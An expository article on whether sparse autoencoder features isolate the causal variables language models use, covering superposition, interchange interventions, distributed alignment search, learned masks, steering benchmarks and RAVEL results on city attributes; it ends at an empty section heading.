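# Do Sparse Autoencoder Features Isolate the Variables a Language Model Uses?

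## What it means to locate a variable inside a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. Much of the work concerns language models, which predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) of a text. Training produces a model's inner workings by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the predictions are good. The trained model completes "Paris is a city in the country of" with "France", although no line of its code mentions France. Presumably, some quantity in the computation represents the country the city is in. Locating that variable means finding which of the model's internal numbers carry it, and showing that changing those numbers changes the country and leaves the rest alone.

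Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a popular tool for finding variables inside a language model. An SAE is an auxiliary network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a long list of features, almost all of them zero at any one moment. It is trained without labels, and many of its features have meanings that people can describe, but this does not show that the model computes with them. For example, a feature may be active on every French city but play no part when the model names the city's country. Determining whether the model uses the feature requires an experiment that changes it.

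### Hidden vectors and shared neurons

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has one list of numbers for every token, called the hidden vector. In Meta's Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, each hidden vector has 4,096 entries. Most experiments on SAEs and causal variables study the residual stream, the running sum that each layer takes its input from and adds its output to. In these experiments, a neuron is one dimension of the hidden vector.

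Neurons in language models are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) describe in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. One explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) define in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* as the case in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that when there are more features than neurons, the pigeonhole principle rules out a separate neuron for each feature, so features have to share neurons.

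*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) illustrates the trade-off with a tiny network that has two dimensions in which to store five features of unequal importance. When the features are dense, meaning many are active at once, the network learns to store only the two most important, in directions at right angles to each other. When the features are sparse, it can store more than two, but their directions can no longer all be at right angles. Some therefore interfere, so that a large value along one direction also produces a smaller value along its neighbours. This interference is tolerable because sparse features that overlap are seldom active together.

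*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cautions that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves imply superposition. Two concepts can also spread over two neurons because the network stores them at an angle to the neuron axes. Cunningham and colleagues note that there is little reason to expect features in the residual stream to line up with the axes. Rotating the coordinates corrects this misalignment, but separating features in superposition requires more directions than the hidden vector has dimensions.

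### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE supplies the larger set. Cunningham and colleagues start from the assumption that every hidden vector is a sum $x = \sum_j a_j g_j$, where the $g_j$ are the unknown features of the network and only a few of the coefficients $a_j$ differ from zero. If so, an algorithm that processes enough hidden vectors may be able to recover the directions. In the standard form, which Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, write out, the SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder:

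$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_x) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The encoder multiplies the hidden vector $x$ by a matrix of learned weights $W_e$, with learned offsets $b_x$ and $b_e$, and the ReLU function replaces negative results with zero. The result is the code $f$, which has one number per SAE feature. The decoder multiplies each column of $W_d$ by the value of its feature and adds them up to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Each feature thus has a number, its activation, and a direction that it writes into the hidden vector. The number of features is called the dictionary width. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on Llama 2 7B with a width of 16,384, four times the length of the hidden vector.

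Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small, on average over a large collection of hidden vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the hidden vector and its reconstruction. The difference between them, $x - \hat{x}$, is the reconstruction error, and researchers who edit features have to decide how to handle it. The second term is the sum of the feature activations, so it penalises codes in which many features are active. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Raising it lowers L0, the average number of features active on a token, and usually worsens the reconstruction. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

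Cunningham and colleagues hoped that for every feature $g_j$ of the network, the dictionary would contain a direction close to it. Their main evidence was an interpretability score. A language model wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to predict the feature's activations on other texts, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. SAE features in the residual stream scored higher than neurons and directions from classical decompositions, though the advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the last layer. One feature was active almost only on apostrophes, and removing it lowered the model's prediction of a following "s" the most. Two other features also responded to apostrophes, one in words like "we'll" and one in words like "don't".

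An individual SAE feature may not correspond to a variable the model uses, for two reasons. First, a single human concept may occupy several features, so the variable "country" could be a set of features even in a good dictionary. Second, the training loss does not include the model's output. An SAE achieves a low loss by reproducing hidden vectors with few active features, whether or not later layers use the resulting directions.

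### Causal variables and interchange interventions

A causal variable is a quantity in an algorithm that researchers propose as a summary of how the model solves a task. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) propose a short algorithm for questions about cities. Its four variables are the city's country, continent and language, and the attribute the prompt asks for. The prompt determines the values of all four, and the algorithm outputs the value of the requested attribute. Given "Paris is a city in the continent of", the variables are France, Europe, French and "continent", and the algorithm outputs Europe.

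This algorithm is small enough that we can work out what happens when one variable takes its value from another input. For example, the base input, on which the algorithm runs, could be a prompt about Paris, and the source input, which supplies the replacement value, could be a prompt about Tokyo. If we set the country variable to Japan and leave the others unchanged, the algorithm outputs Japan when the prompt asks for the country. It still outputs Europe when the prompt asks for the continent, because the continent variable has its original value.

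An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, performs the same operation on the language model. The experimenter runs the model on the Tokyo prompt and records the values of the chosen features in the hidden vector at the city token. They then run the model on the Paris prompt, overwrite those features with the recorded values, and let the remaining layers run. The replacement values come from a real input because, as Huang and colleagues explain, no input ever produces most of the values one could write into a network, and the resulting behaviour would be little evidence of how the network normally works.

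If the chosen features carry exactly the variable that the experimenter has in mind, the model and the algorithm will agree after every such swap. For Paris and Tokyo the predictions are these:

| Swapped from Tokyo into Paris | Answer on the country prompt | Answer on the continent prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | France | Europe |
| Country features | Japan | Europe |
| Continent features | France | Asia |
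| The whole hidden vector | Japan | Asia |

The row for the continent features follows the labelling rule in the methods section and appendix of Chaudhary and Geiger's paper. A prompt about the targeted attribute takes the answer of the source city, and a prompt about the other attribute keeps the answer of the base city. Swapping the continent features therefore gives Asia on the continent prompt and France on the country prompt. The paper's introduction confusingly gives Europe as the expected output when the continent features are the target, but Europe is the right answer to a continent prompt after a swap of the *country* features.

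These labels assume that the model stores country and continent separately. A model might instead retrieve the country first and derive the continent from it in a later layer. Swapping only the country would then change the continent to Asia too, and even the correct features would fail the test. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not keep two attributes fully separable, and they treat such a failure as information about how the model stores knowledge. So when every method scores low on a pair of attributes, the cause could be either the methods or the model, an ambiguity that doesn't arise when only SAE features score low.

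Over many pairs of base and source inputs, the share of swaps after which the model's output equals the algorithm's output is the interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{model after swap} = \text{algorithm after swap}\,\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of pairs of a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, and the bracket equals 1 when the model and the algorithm agree and 0 otherwise. A score of 100 percent means that they agree on every swap in $D$. Researchers usually restrict $D$ to cities for which the unedited model already answers correctly, so that success and failure are easy to tell apart.

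### Learning the subspace from labels

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a toy network in which swapping a neuron misses a variable that is present. The network computes the logical "and" of two inputs, each 0 for false or 1 for true. Its hidden vector is the input pair rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" when the two hidden numbers add up to more than 1.8. The base input (0, 1) has hidden vector (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (1, 1) has hidden vector (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the base's first input with the source's should give "true and true", so the network should output "true". But swapping only the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network still outputs "false".

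If we rotate both hidden vectors back by 20 degrees before the swap, they become (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the first coordinate is exactly the first argument. The swap then yields (1, 1). When we rotate this vector forward again, its coordinates sum to 1.88 and the network outputs "true". The network has two neurons for its two variables, so it has no superposition, but neither neuron isolates a variable.

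In this toy the right rotation is known in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns it by gradient descent. In the economical form that Huang and colleagues use, the method learns $k$ directions at right angles to one another, the rows of a matrix $W$, and builds the edited hidden vector as

$$h' = (I - W^\top W)\,h_{\text{base}} + W^\top W\,h_{\text{source}}$$

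The product $W^\top W$ projects a vector onto the learned subspace. The formula takes the part of the hidden vector inside that subspace from Tokyo and the rest from Paris. The edited vector goes back into the model, the remaining layers run, and a loss function measures how far the output is from the label the algorithm prescribes. Training changes only $W$, not the language model.

The labels determine what the subspace must do. If the only label is "Japan" on the country prompt, DAS looks for any subspace that transports the country, and that subspace may also transport the continent. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed a multi-task version whose training set also includes prompts about other attributes, labeled with the base city's answer. Both versions require knowing the variable in advance and having examples of successful swaps, whereas training an SAE requires neither.

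### Three scores and their floor

A good set of country features has to change the country and spare everything else, so Huang and colleagues measure the two achievements separately. The cause score for an attribute is the share of swaps after which a prompt about that attribute gives the source city's value. The isolation score is the share of swaps after which a prompt about another attribute still gives the base city's value, averaged over all the other attributes. The disentangle score is the plain average of the two:

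$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation})$$

Mueller and colleagues strike much the same balance with a single accuracy score. Half of their base prompts ask for the attribute being changed and half do not, so changing that attribute and preserving the others count equally toward the score.

The scale runs from 0 to 100, but its useful range starts around 50, because a method can score 50 without any information about where the variable is. Suppose the experimenter targets the country and swaps nothing. The country prompt still yields France, so the cause score is 0, and the continent prompt still yields Europe, so the isolation score is 100. The average is 50. If the experimenter instead replaces the whole hidden vector with the one from Tokyo, the answers become Japan and Asia. The cause score is then 100 and the isolation score is 0, so the average is still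 50.

That derivation assumes that the two cities always differ in both attributes and that a full swap transfers the source city's answers perfectly. Neither condition holds exactly in real data. When Huang and colleagues replaced the entire hidden vector at one token, the score averaged about 40 across five kinds of entity. Mueller and colleagues got between 45 and 53 on city attributes, averaged over layers. Some of these swaps scored lower than leaving the model unchanged would have. A full swap can score below 50 because other tokens or earlier layers may already have passed on some of the information, and because a mixture of two cities can lead the model to a third answer that counts toward neither score.

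Shared attributes raise the trivial score. If the source city is Berlin instead of Tokyo, a full swap leaves the continent answer at Europe, which counts as a success for isolation. If $s$ is the share of city pairs on the same continent, a full swap that targets the country scores up to $(100 + 100s)/2$. An empty swap that targets the continent can score the same, since the source city's continent is often the original one. With cities spread evenly over four continents, $s$ is one quarter and the trivial score is 62.5. With half the cities on one continent and the rest split equally between two others, it is about 69. Chaudhary and Geiger used 40 cities and 1,600 interventions per target, which matches the number of ordered pairs when each city is also paired with itself. A score from such a set is hard to interpret without knowing how many pairs share the answer.

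### What an SAE has to beat

Papers use the word "neuron" for two things. Mueller and colleagues define it as a single dimension of any hidden vector, and the studies of city attributes use it that way. Elsewhere it means an MLP neuron, a unit in the MLP block of a transformer layer, which applies a non-linear function to each unit separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) study MLP neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and find that they are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 239,616 MLP neurons in total according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), while its hidden vector at any one layer has only a few thousand dimensions.

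Each MLP neuron has its own non-linear function, so there is some reason to expect a network to align concepts with individual neurons. Dimensions of the residual stream have no such function, and their axes are close to an arbitrary choice of coordinates. If an SAE only ties with residual-stream dimensions, it has done no better than units that there was little reason to expect to be meaningful, and the result does not show how the SAE would compare with MLP neurons.

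Hidden-vector dimensions serve as the baseline because they are available without further training. If a learned mask, which selects the units to swap, picks out the country as well from the raw dimensions as from the SAE features, then the SAE has added nothing for this purpose, however interpretable its features seem. DAS serves as the upper reference, or "skyline", because it uses the intervention labels to learn a subspace for the variable under test. A high DAS score also shows that the hidden vector contains a linear subspace with the desired effect. Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that an SAE whose features spanned the same subspaces could match DAS, so a gap between the two reflects a shortfall in the dictionary or in the selection of features from it, not in the model's representation. DAS is not a strict upper bound, since gradient descent can settle on a poor subspace, and a mask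 over raw dimensions scored higher than DAS in a few of the comparisons by Mueller and colleagues.

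## How features are chosen and swapped

The SAE that Huang and colleagues trained on Llama 2 7B has 16,384 features, so there are $2^{16384}$ sets of features that might encode a city's country. Training the SAE doesn't show which set to swap, so researchers have to choose one. If the swap fails, either the SAE has no suitable features or they chose the wrong ones.

Some studies try many swaps and keep the features that lead to the right answers. Others choose features using only activations, keeping those that are active when a concept is present. Swapping features chosen by the first method tests whether any set of features in the dictionary can change the variable. Swapping features chosen by activation also tests whether the features that respond to a concept are the ones the model uses for it, and often they are not.

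### The learned binary mask

Chaudhary and Geiger and Mueller and colleagues learn the choice from interventions, with a method that goes by the names differential binary masking and desiderata-based masking (DBM). Every feature gets a trainable number $m$, which controls how much of its activation on the source input replaces its activation on the base input:

$$f' = \big(1-\sigma(m/T)\big)\,f_{\text{base}} + \sigma(m/T)\,f_{\text{source}}$$

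The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At 0 the feature keeps its base value, at 1 it takes its source value, and in between it takes a mixture of the two. The researchers want a yes or no for each feature, but gradient descent cannot learn this directly because a small change in $m$ would either leave the choice unchanged or flip it, with no slope to follow. The mixture provides a slope. Training starts with a high temperature $T$ and lowers it until every feature is close to fully swapped or fully kept.

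Suppose a feature has $m = 0.5$ and activations of 1 on the Paris prompt and 4 on the Tokyo prompt. At $T = 10$, the sigmoid of 0.05 is about 0.512, so the swapped value is $1 + 3 \times 0.512 \approx 2.54$, roughly halfway between the two activations. At $T = 0.1$, the sigmoid of 5 is about 0.993, so the value is 3.98, close to the Tokyo activation. If $m$ is $-0.5$ instead, the value at $T = 0.1$ is 1.02, close to the Paris activation, so at low temperature the sign of $m$ determines whether the feature is swapped.

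Training uses labelled swaps, as in DAS, but adjusts only the numbers $m$, one per feature. Mueller and colleagues apply the procedure to SAE features, principal components and raw dimensions.

An SAE test of this kind is only partly unsupervised, because the dictionary is trained without labels but the mask is trained with them. DAS can rotate its directions freely, whereas the mask can only select from directions the SAE has already fixed. A high score shows that the dictionary contains a set of features that changes the variable when swapped. A low score is weaker evidence that no such set exists, since gradient descent may have missed one.

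As with DAS, the mask must be trained with labels that show what should stay unchanged. If it is trained only on country prompts, it can do very well by swapping every feature. Huang and colleagues, who applied the mask to raw dimensions, reported that swapping more dimensions generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolation score. They tried two ways of restraining the mask. One adds a penalty $\lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$ to the loss and then keeps only the dimensions whose sigmoid is very near 1. The penalty pulls each $m$ towards 0, where the sigmoid is one half, and the cut-off excludes the dimensions that end up there. The other, the multi-task training they also used for DAS, raised the disentangle score from 52.2 to 53.7 on unseen entities and from 49.8 to 53.9 on unseen prompt templates.

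If a sparse feature is inactive on both the base and the source input, its swapped value is 0 whatever its mask value $m$ is, so the example gives no information about whether to select it. For example, a dictionary might have one feature for each country, while the training set has no Mongolian city. The Mongolia feature never becomes active, so its $m$ stays near its starting value (or drifts towards 0 under a penalty), and whether it ends up in the selected set is arbitrary. A test on Ulaanbaatar might then fail even though the dictionary has exactly the right feature. Raw dimensions don't have this problem because they are almost never exactly 0, so every training pair gives some information about each of them.

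### What a swap of SAE features transfers

After the swap, the decoder turns the edited features back into a hidden vector. This vector lacks the reconstruction error, so researchers usually add back the error of the base input.

The effect of this remedy follows from the definitions. Write the base vector as $x_b = W_d f_b + b_d + e_b$, where $e_b$ is its reconstruction error, and let $S$ be the set of selected features. Swapping the features in $S$, decoding, and adding $e_b$ gives

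$$x' = W_d f' + b_d + e_b = x_b + \sum_{j \in S} \big(f_{s,j} - f_{b,j}\big)\, d_j$$

Here $f_{b,j}$ and $f_{s,j}$ are the activations of feature $j$ on the base and source inputs, and $d_j$ is its decoder direction. The decoder's offset and the unselected features cancel, so the edited vector is the base vector plus, for each selected feature, the change in its activation from base to source times its decoder direction. If $S$ is empty, the base vector is unchanged.

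Now let $S$ contain every feature. The sum becomes the difference between the two reconstructions, and the result is

$$x' = x_s - e_s + e_b$$

This is the source vector with the base's error $e_b$ in place of its own error $e_s$. No selection of features can transfer information about the country that is in $e_s$. Any such information in $e_b$ remains, so the model may receive information about Tokyo from the features and some about Paris from the error.

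A two-number example shows how large the loss can be. Let the base vector be (1, 0.5) and the source vector (4, 2), and suppose later layers read the country from the sum of the two numbers, which is 1.5 for the base and 6 for the source. An SAE with a single feature reproduces the first number perfectly and misses the second. Swapping that feature gives (4, 0.5), with a sum of 4.5, so a third of the difference between base and source is not transferred. A mask over the raw dimensions could reach 6 by selecting both numbers, and DAS could reach it with a single direction, the diagonal. Neither method has a reconstruction error, so this loss affects only SAE features.

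The sparsity penalty puts some of the variable in the error even when the dictionary has the right direction. For one feature with a unit-length direction, the training loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, where $a$ is how much of the direction the hidden vector contains. The minimum is at $f = a - \lambda/2$, so the activation is always slightly too small. With $\lambda = 1$ and $a = 4$, the best activation is 3.5, so if the feature is inactive on the base input, the swap adds 3.5 instead of 4. If the feature is active on both inputs, the two shortfalls cancel and the transfer is exact. SAEs that keep the $k$ largest activations have no penalty and avoid this shortfall, but they still drop the activations outside the top $k$.

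An experimenter can also leave out the error and insert only the reconstruction. The edited vector is then $x_b - e_b$ plus the same sum, which differs from the base vector even if the experimenter selects no features. This difference alone can erase knowledge. When Chaudhary and Geiger ran GPT-2 small on reconstructed vectors without any swap, using one of their dictionaries at layer 1, it could still answer at most 1 percent of the city questions it had answered correctly before. A low isolation score under this convention might mean that the features fail to separate country from continent, or only that the reconstruction has lost the information about both. Huang and colleagues define the map from SAE features back to hidden vectors as the decoder alone, which drops the error, and warn that a larger reconstruction loss makes the method less faithful to the model. Adding the error back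 tests the features better, because the model's behaviour then changes only through them.

With the error in place, the common interventions on a feature differ only in how much of its direction they add:

| Intervention on feature $j$ | Amount of $d_j$ added to the hidden vector |
|---|---|
| Interchange | Source activation minus base activation |
| Zero-ablation (removal) | Minus the base activation |
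| Mean-ablation | A reference average minus the base activation |
| Steering | An amount the experimenter sets |

A finding about how features respond to ablation or steering is also relevant to interchange interventions, though these change features by different amounts and may give different results.

### Selection by probe

In the original test of an SAE on city attributes, Huang and colleagues chose SAE features by training a probe, a linear classifier that predicts an attribute such as the country from the feature activations. An L1 penalty pushed most of the probe's weights to zero, and they swapped the features with weights above a threshold. They selected principal components in the same way, and used the mask only on raw dimensions.

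The SAE features scored 48.6 on unseen entities, and the masked raw dimensions scored 52.2. This gap does not show that the dictionary was worse, because only the raw dimensions were selected with a mask learned from swaps. The later studies that used the mask for both are fairer to SAEs on this point.

A probe can select features that later layers don't use, because it only needs a feature to vary with the country. It can also miss features that matter. If three features are active on Japanese cities and each predicts Japan equally well, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the others, because the extra weights don't improve accuracy. But the model may add up all three, in which case swapping only the one the probe kept would transfer about a third of the signal.

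### Why activation scores and intervention effects come apart

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, examine this mismatch mathematically and then measure it. They define the intervention attribution as the first-order effect of an edit on the model's output, averaged over prompts:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big]$$

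$H$ is the activation, $\Delta(H)$ is the edit, and $F$ is the output of interest, here the log-probability of the right answer. One backward pass per prompt computes the gradient $\nabla F$, which gives the slope of the output in every direction. Discovery scores such as correlations, differences between class means, rank tests and probe weights use only activations and outputs from natural prompts.

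Their first result is that such scores do not, in general, determine the attribution. For two prompts with hidden vectors $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a direction $v$ perpendicular to their difference, the proof defines a new function $F_t(x) = F(x) + t\,v^\top(x - x_1)$. The added term is zero at both $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the two functions agree on all the observed data and get the same discovery scores. But their slopes along $v$ differ by $t$, which can be any number, so an edit along $v$ could have any effect. With more prompts, the same argument applies to every edit that, on average, points outside the span of the observed differences.

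The theorem concerns a class of functions to which one may add any linear term, whereas a trained network is a single fixed function whose gradient we can compute. No such $v$ would exist if the activations varied in every direction. But in the experiments, each group of comparable prompts in the evaluation set had at most eleven members, so the observed differences within a group spanned at most ten of the hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside that span.

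The second result accounts for the gap between what a probe predicts and what an intervention does. Guo and colleagues regress the output on a feature's score, multiply the slope by the size of the edit, and call the result the probe-implied change $\rho$. They prove the exact identity

$$\rho(\Delta) - \alpha(\Delta) = s + c - e$$

The Stein residual $s$ arises because the regression fits a slope across prompts, while the intervention depends on the slope at each prompt. It is zero if the output is a linear function of the activations or if the activations follow a (non-degenerate) Gaussian distribution. The omitted-variable term $c$ arises because the probe's estimate of a feature's effect includes the effects of everything that varies with it. In the paper's smallest example, two coordinates always have the same value and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate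 predicts a change of 1 for a unit edit there, but the true effect is 0. The covariance term $e$ matters when the edit is larger on prompts where the model is more, or less, sensitive. It is zero for steering by a fixed amount, but it can matter for ablation, which removes a different amount on each prompt, and for interchange swaps, which vary in size from pair to pair.

To measure the gap in practice, they took one residual-stream SAE from each of four models and ran eleven tasks, including country capitals, country languages, antonyms and simple arithmetic. They chose features on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others. All edits kept the SAE's reconstruction error. In the table of main results, the first column of figures comes from features selected by FDFI, a feature-importance test. The next two columns come from removing such features one at a time. The last two come from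 removing sets of up to ten features on held-out prompts, and are in standard deviations of the log-probability.

| Model | Attribution as a share of the probe coefficient (median) | Gradient predicts the sign | Probe predicts the sign | Effect of set chosen by attribution | Effect of set chosen by probe coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 0.467 | 0.013 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 0.511 | 0.006 |
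| Gemma 2 9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 2.165 | 0.028 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 0.310 | 0.0008 |

The probe predicts the sign of a feature's effect correctly less than half the time, mostly because the paper counts a prediction of zero as a miss. The probe reads only the final token, so it predicts no change for a feature that is inactive there. On the first three models, about a third of the selected features had a real effect but a probe prediction of practically zero. Probes that average over all token positions largely avoid this problem, but they still disagreed in sign with the attribution in 16 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the model and the averaging method.

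Some of the gradient's success is also nearly guaranteed, because a derivative should predict the effects of very small steps. It did, with a median ratio of 1.00 between the realised and predicted effects. Larger steps are a better test. The comparison covered 28 combinations of model and task, and a score succeeded when its top-ranked feature had the largest steering response. Random choice would succeed about 3.3 times. For a step of one standard deviation, attribution succeeded in all 28, the probe coefficient in 2 and the importance test in 4. Attribution succeeded in 16 when the step equalled the feature's highest observed activation, and in 5, little better than chance, when the step was five times that.

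The comparison between sets of features needs similar qualifications. The attribution sets contained the features with the largest predicted ablation effect, and the sets were then compared by ablation effect, so the attribution sets were likely to win. Still, they beat the sets chosen by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient in all 28 combinations. They beat the sets from the importance test in 23 of 28, with a confidence interval that includes zero when tasks are resampled. The authors specified this analysis after seeing the aggregate results.

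One of their examples shows why a sum of single-feature predictions is a poor guide to swapping many features together. On the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is", the gradient predicted that removing either of two ten-feature sets would make "Italian" more likely, but both removals made it less likely. On the same prompt, the predictions for single features were close to the actual effects. A learned mask avoids this particular problem because its training loss is computed from the whole swap, including interactions between features.

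A large effect is also not enough to locate a variable. A feature whose removal damages every answer about a city would have a high attribution on the country prompt, but swapping it would ruin the isolation score. The paper supports choosing features by the effects of editing them, though the labels are still needed to determine which effects count as success.

### Steering is a different test

Much of the public argument over whether SAE features are useful concerns steering, in which an experimenter pushes a model's output towards a concept by turning up a feature. The experimenter doesn't take the feature's value from a source input, use an algorithm to predict the answer, or check that related facts stay unchanged. Still, steering is where the choice of features has most visibly changed a conclusion.

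*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other ways of steering the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It took 500 concepts for each of two layers per model from the feature labels in Gemma Scope, a collection of openly released SAEs for these models. Every concept therefore already had an SAE feature, which if anything favoured SAEs. For each concept, the researchers steered the model as it answered ten instructions, using half of the instructions to pick the steering strength and the other half to measure the result. A language model graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it addressed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer with a 0 on any of them scored 0 overall.

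Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning. SAEs did worse than even the difference in means, which subtracts the average hidden vector of texts without the concept from that of texts with it. SAEs were also not competitive at detecting whether a text contained a concept. The supervised methods had 144 labelled examples per concept. The SAE had only a feature whose label matched the concept, and automatic labelling usually derives a label from the texts that activate the feature.

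Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that this was the wrong way to pick features. They distinguish input features, which respond to certain tokens, from output features, which make the model produce certain tokens. To tell them apart, they first multiply a feature's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its last hidden vector into word predictions, a technique called the logit lens. The 20 tokens that come out on top are a guess at what the feature promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they turn the feature up sharply on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and look at the best-ranked of the 20 tokens in the model's predictions:

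$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}$$

Here $r$ is the rank of that token, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. A score near 1 means the feature makes the model output one of the expected tokens almost immediately.

In a sample of 100 features per layer from each of the two Gemma models, high input and high output scores rarely occurred together. A layer 8 feature that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Turning it up moderately had no recognisable effect, and turning it up further produced "school school school", as though the last word had been "primary". Turning up a layer 22 feature with an output score of 0.81 produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Excluding features with low output scores raised the average count of concept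 words per generated text from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4 at the strictest threshold.

They then ran the filter on the AxBench concepts for Gemma 2 9B. The scores below run from 0 to 2. LoRA, a common form of finetuning, trains a small update to the weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one steering direction from labelled examples.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
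| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, replication without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, replication with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is right relative to the original AxBench figures. But their replication already scored higher than those figures before any filtering, perhaps because they had to sample their own instructions or because the grading model is unstable. Relative to their own unfiltered score, the filter improved steering by 86 percent at layer 20 and 21 percent at layer 31. At layer 31, about three quarters of the total gain came from the replication's higher starting score.

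Filtering out features with low output scores also removes their concepts from the average, whereas prompting and finetuning had to steer towards every concept. The filtered figure therefore measures how well SAEs steer when a suitable feature exists, and is not directly comparable to the rows above it. Their comparison does show that AxBench had mixed good and bad steering features, and that activations alone did not separate them.

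Later work on steering has mostly reached similar conclusions. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that taking the features with the highest statistical scores is suboptimal across several methods and tasks. It suggests adding features whose directions are similar to a probe's, since one concept may be split over several features. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses activations only to shortlist the 300 features that are active more often on task prompts than on neutral ones. It then discards those that barely change the model's output distribution when fixed at a reference value. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that SAEs come close to LoRA on AxBench when a supervised procedure selects and labels the features. They also found that the parts of their procedure based only on interpretability picked features that were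 surprisingly effective at causing what their labels describe, so activations are evidently of some use as a guide.

The output score is a poor way to choose features when searching for causal variables. A feature that makes the model output "Japan" whatever the question would steer very well, but it would fail the isolation test when the prompt asked for the continent. The score is just as likely to exclude useful features. Arad and colleagues found that features in the middle layers tend to have low scores on both measures, and suggest that they play intermediate roles. A city's country, stored at the city's token until a later layer uses it, is one such intermediate quantity, so a filter that looks for immediate effects on the next word could discard the features that carry it.

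## Country and continent in GPT-2 small

In 2024, Huang and colleagues published the first benchmark that compared SAE features with other ways of locating an attribute, such as a city's country. Their dataset, RAVEL (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models), covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with four to six attributes for each. A city's attributes are its country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone, and a laureate's include field and year of birth. For the tests on Llama 2 7B, they kept the 400 to 800 entities of each kind for which the model gave the most accurate answers. They swapped features in the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name, at layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for everything else.

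General-purpose SAEs learn from very large and varied collections of text, but Huang and colleagues trained a small one for their experiment. For each kind of entity, they took 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that mention an entity from the training set and collected the hidden vector at the position where they planned to make the swap. With 16,384 features, the SAE had about six training vectors per feature.

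The two methods that learn their features without labels got the lowest disentangle scores. Principal component analysis, which rewrites the hidden vector along the directions in which it varies most, scored 39.5 on unseen entities, and the SAE scored 48.6. (A method based on adversarial probes was barely ahead, at 48.8.) The averages hide a difference between attributes, which the results for unseen cities make visible:

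| Target | SAE: cause | SAE: isolation | Masked raw dimensions: cause | Masked raw dimensions: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 70.0 | 40.4 | 70.6 | 44.8 |
| Continent | 15.2 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 65.9 |
| Language | 5.0 | 91.8 | 54.3 | 42.9 |
| Time zone | 13.6 | 91.1 | 54.0 | 72.2 |
| Latitude | 17.4 | 92.1 | 59.8 | 45.1 |
| Longitude | 21.2 | 93.3 | 57.0 | 44.9 |

For every attribute except the country, swapping the chosen SAE features rarely changed the answer, which is the main reason the isolation score was high. For the country, the SAE features did almost as well as the masked dimensions. Huang and colleagues tuned each method to its best disentangle score. A swap that does nothing scores about 50, so the tuning could favour features that have little effect when swapped.

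### Four released dictionaries

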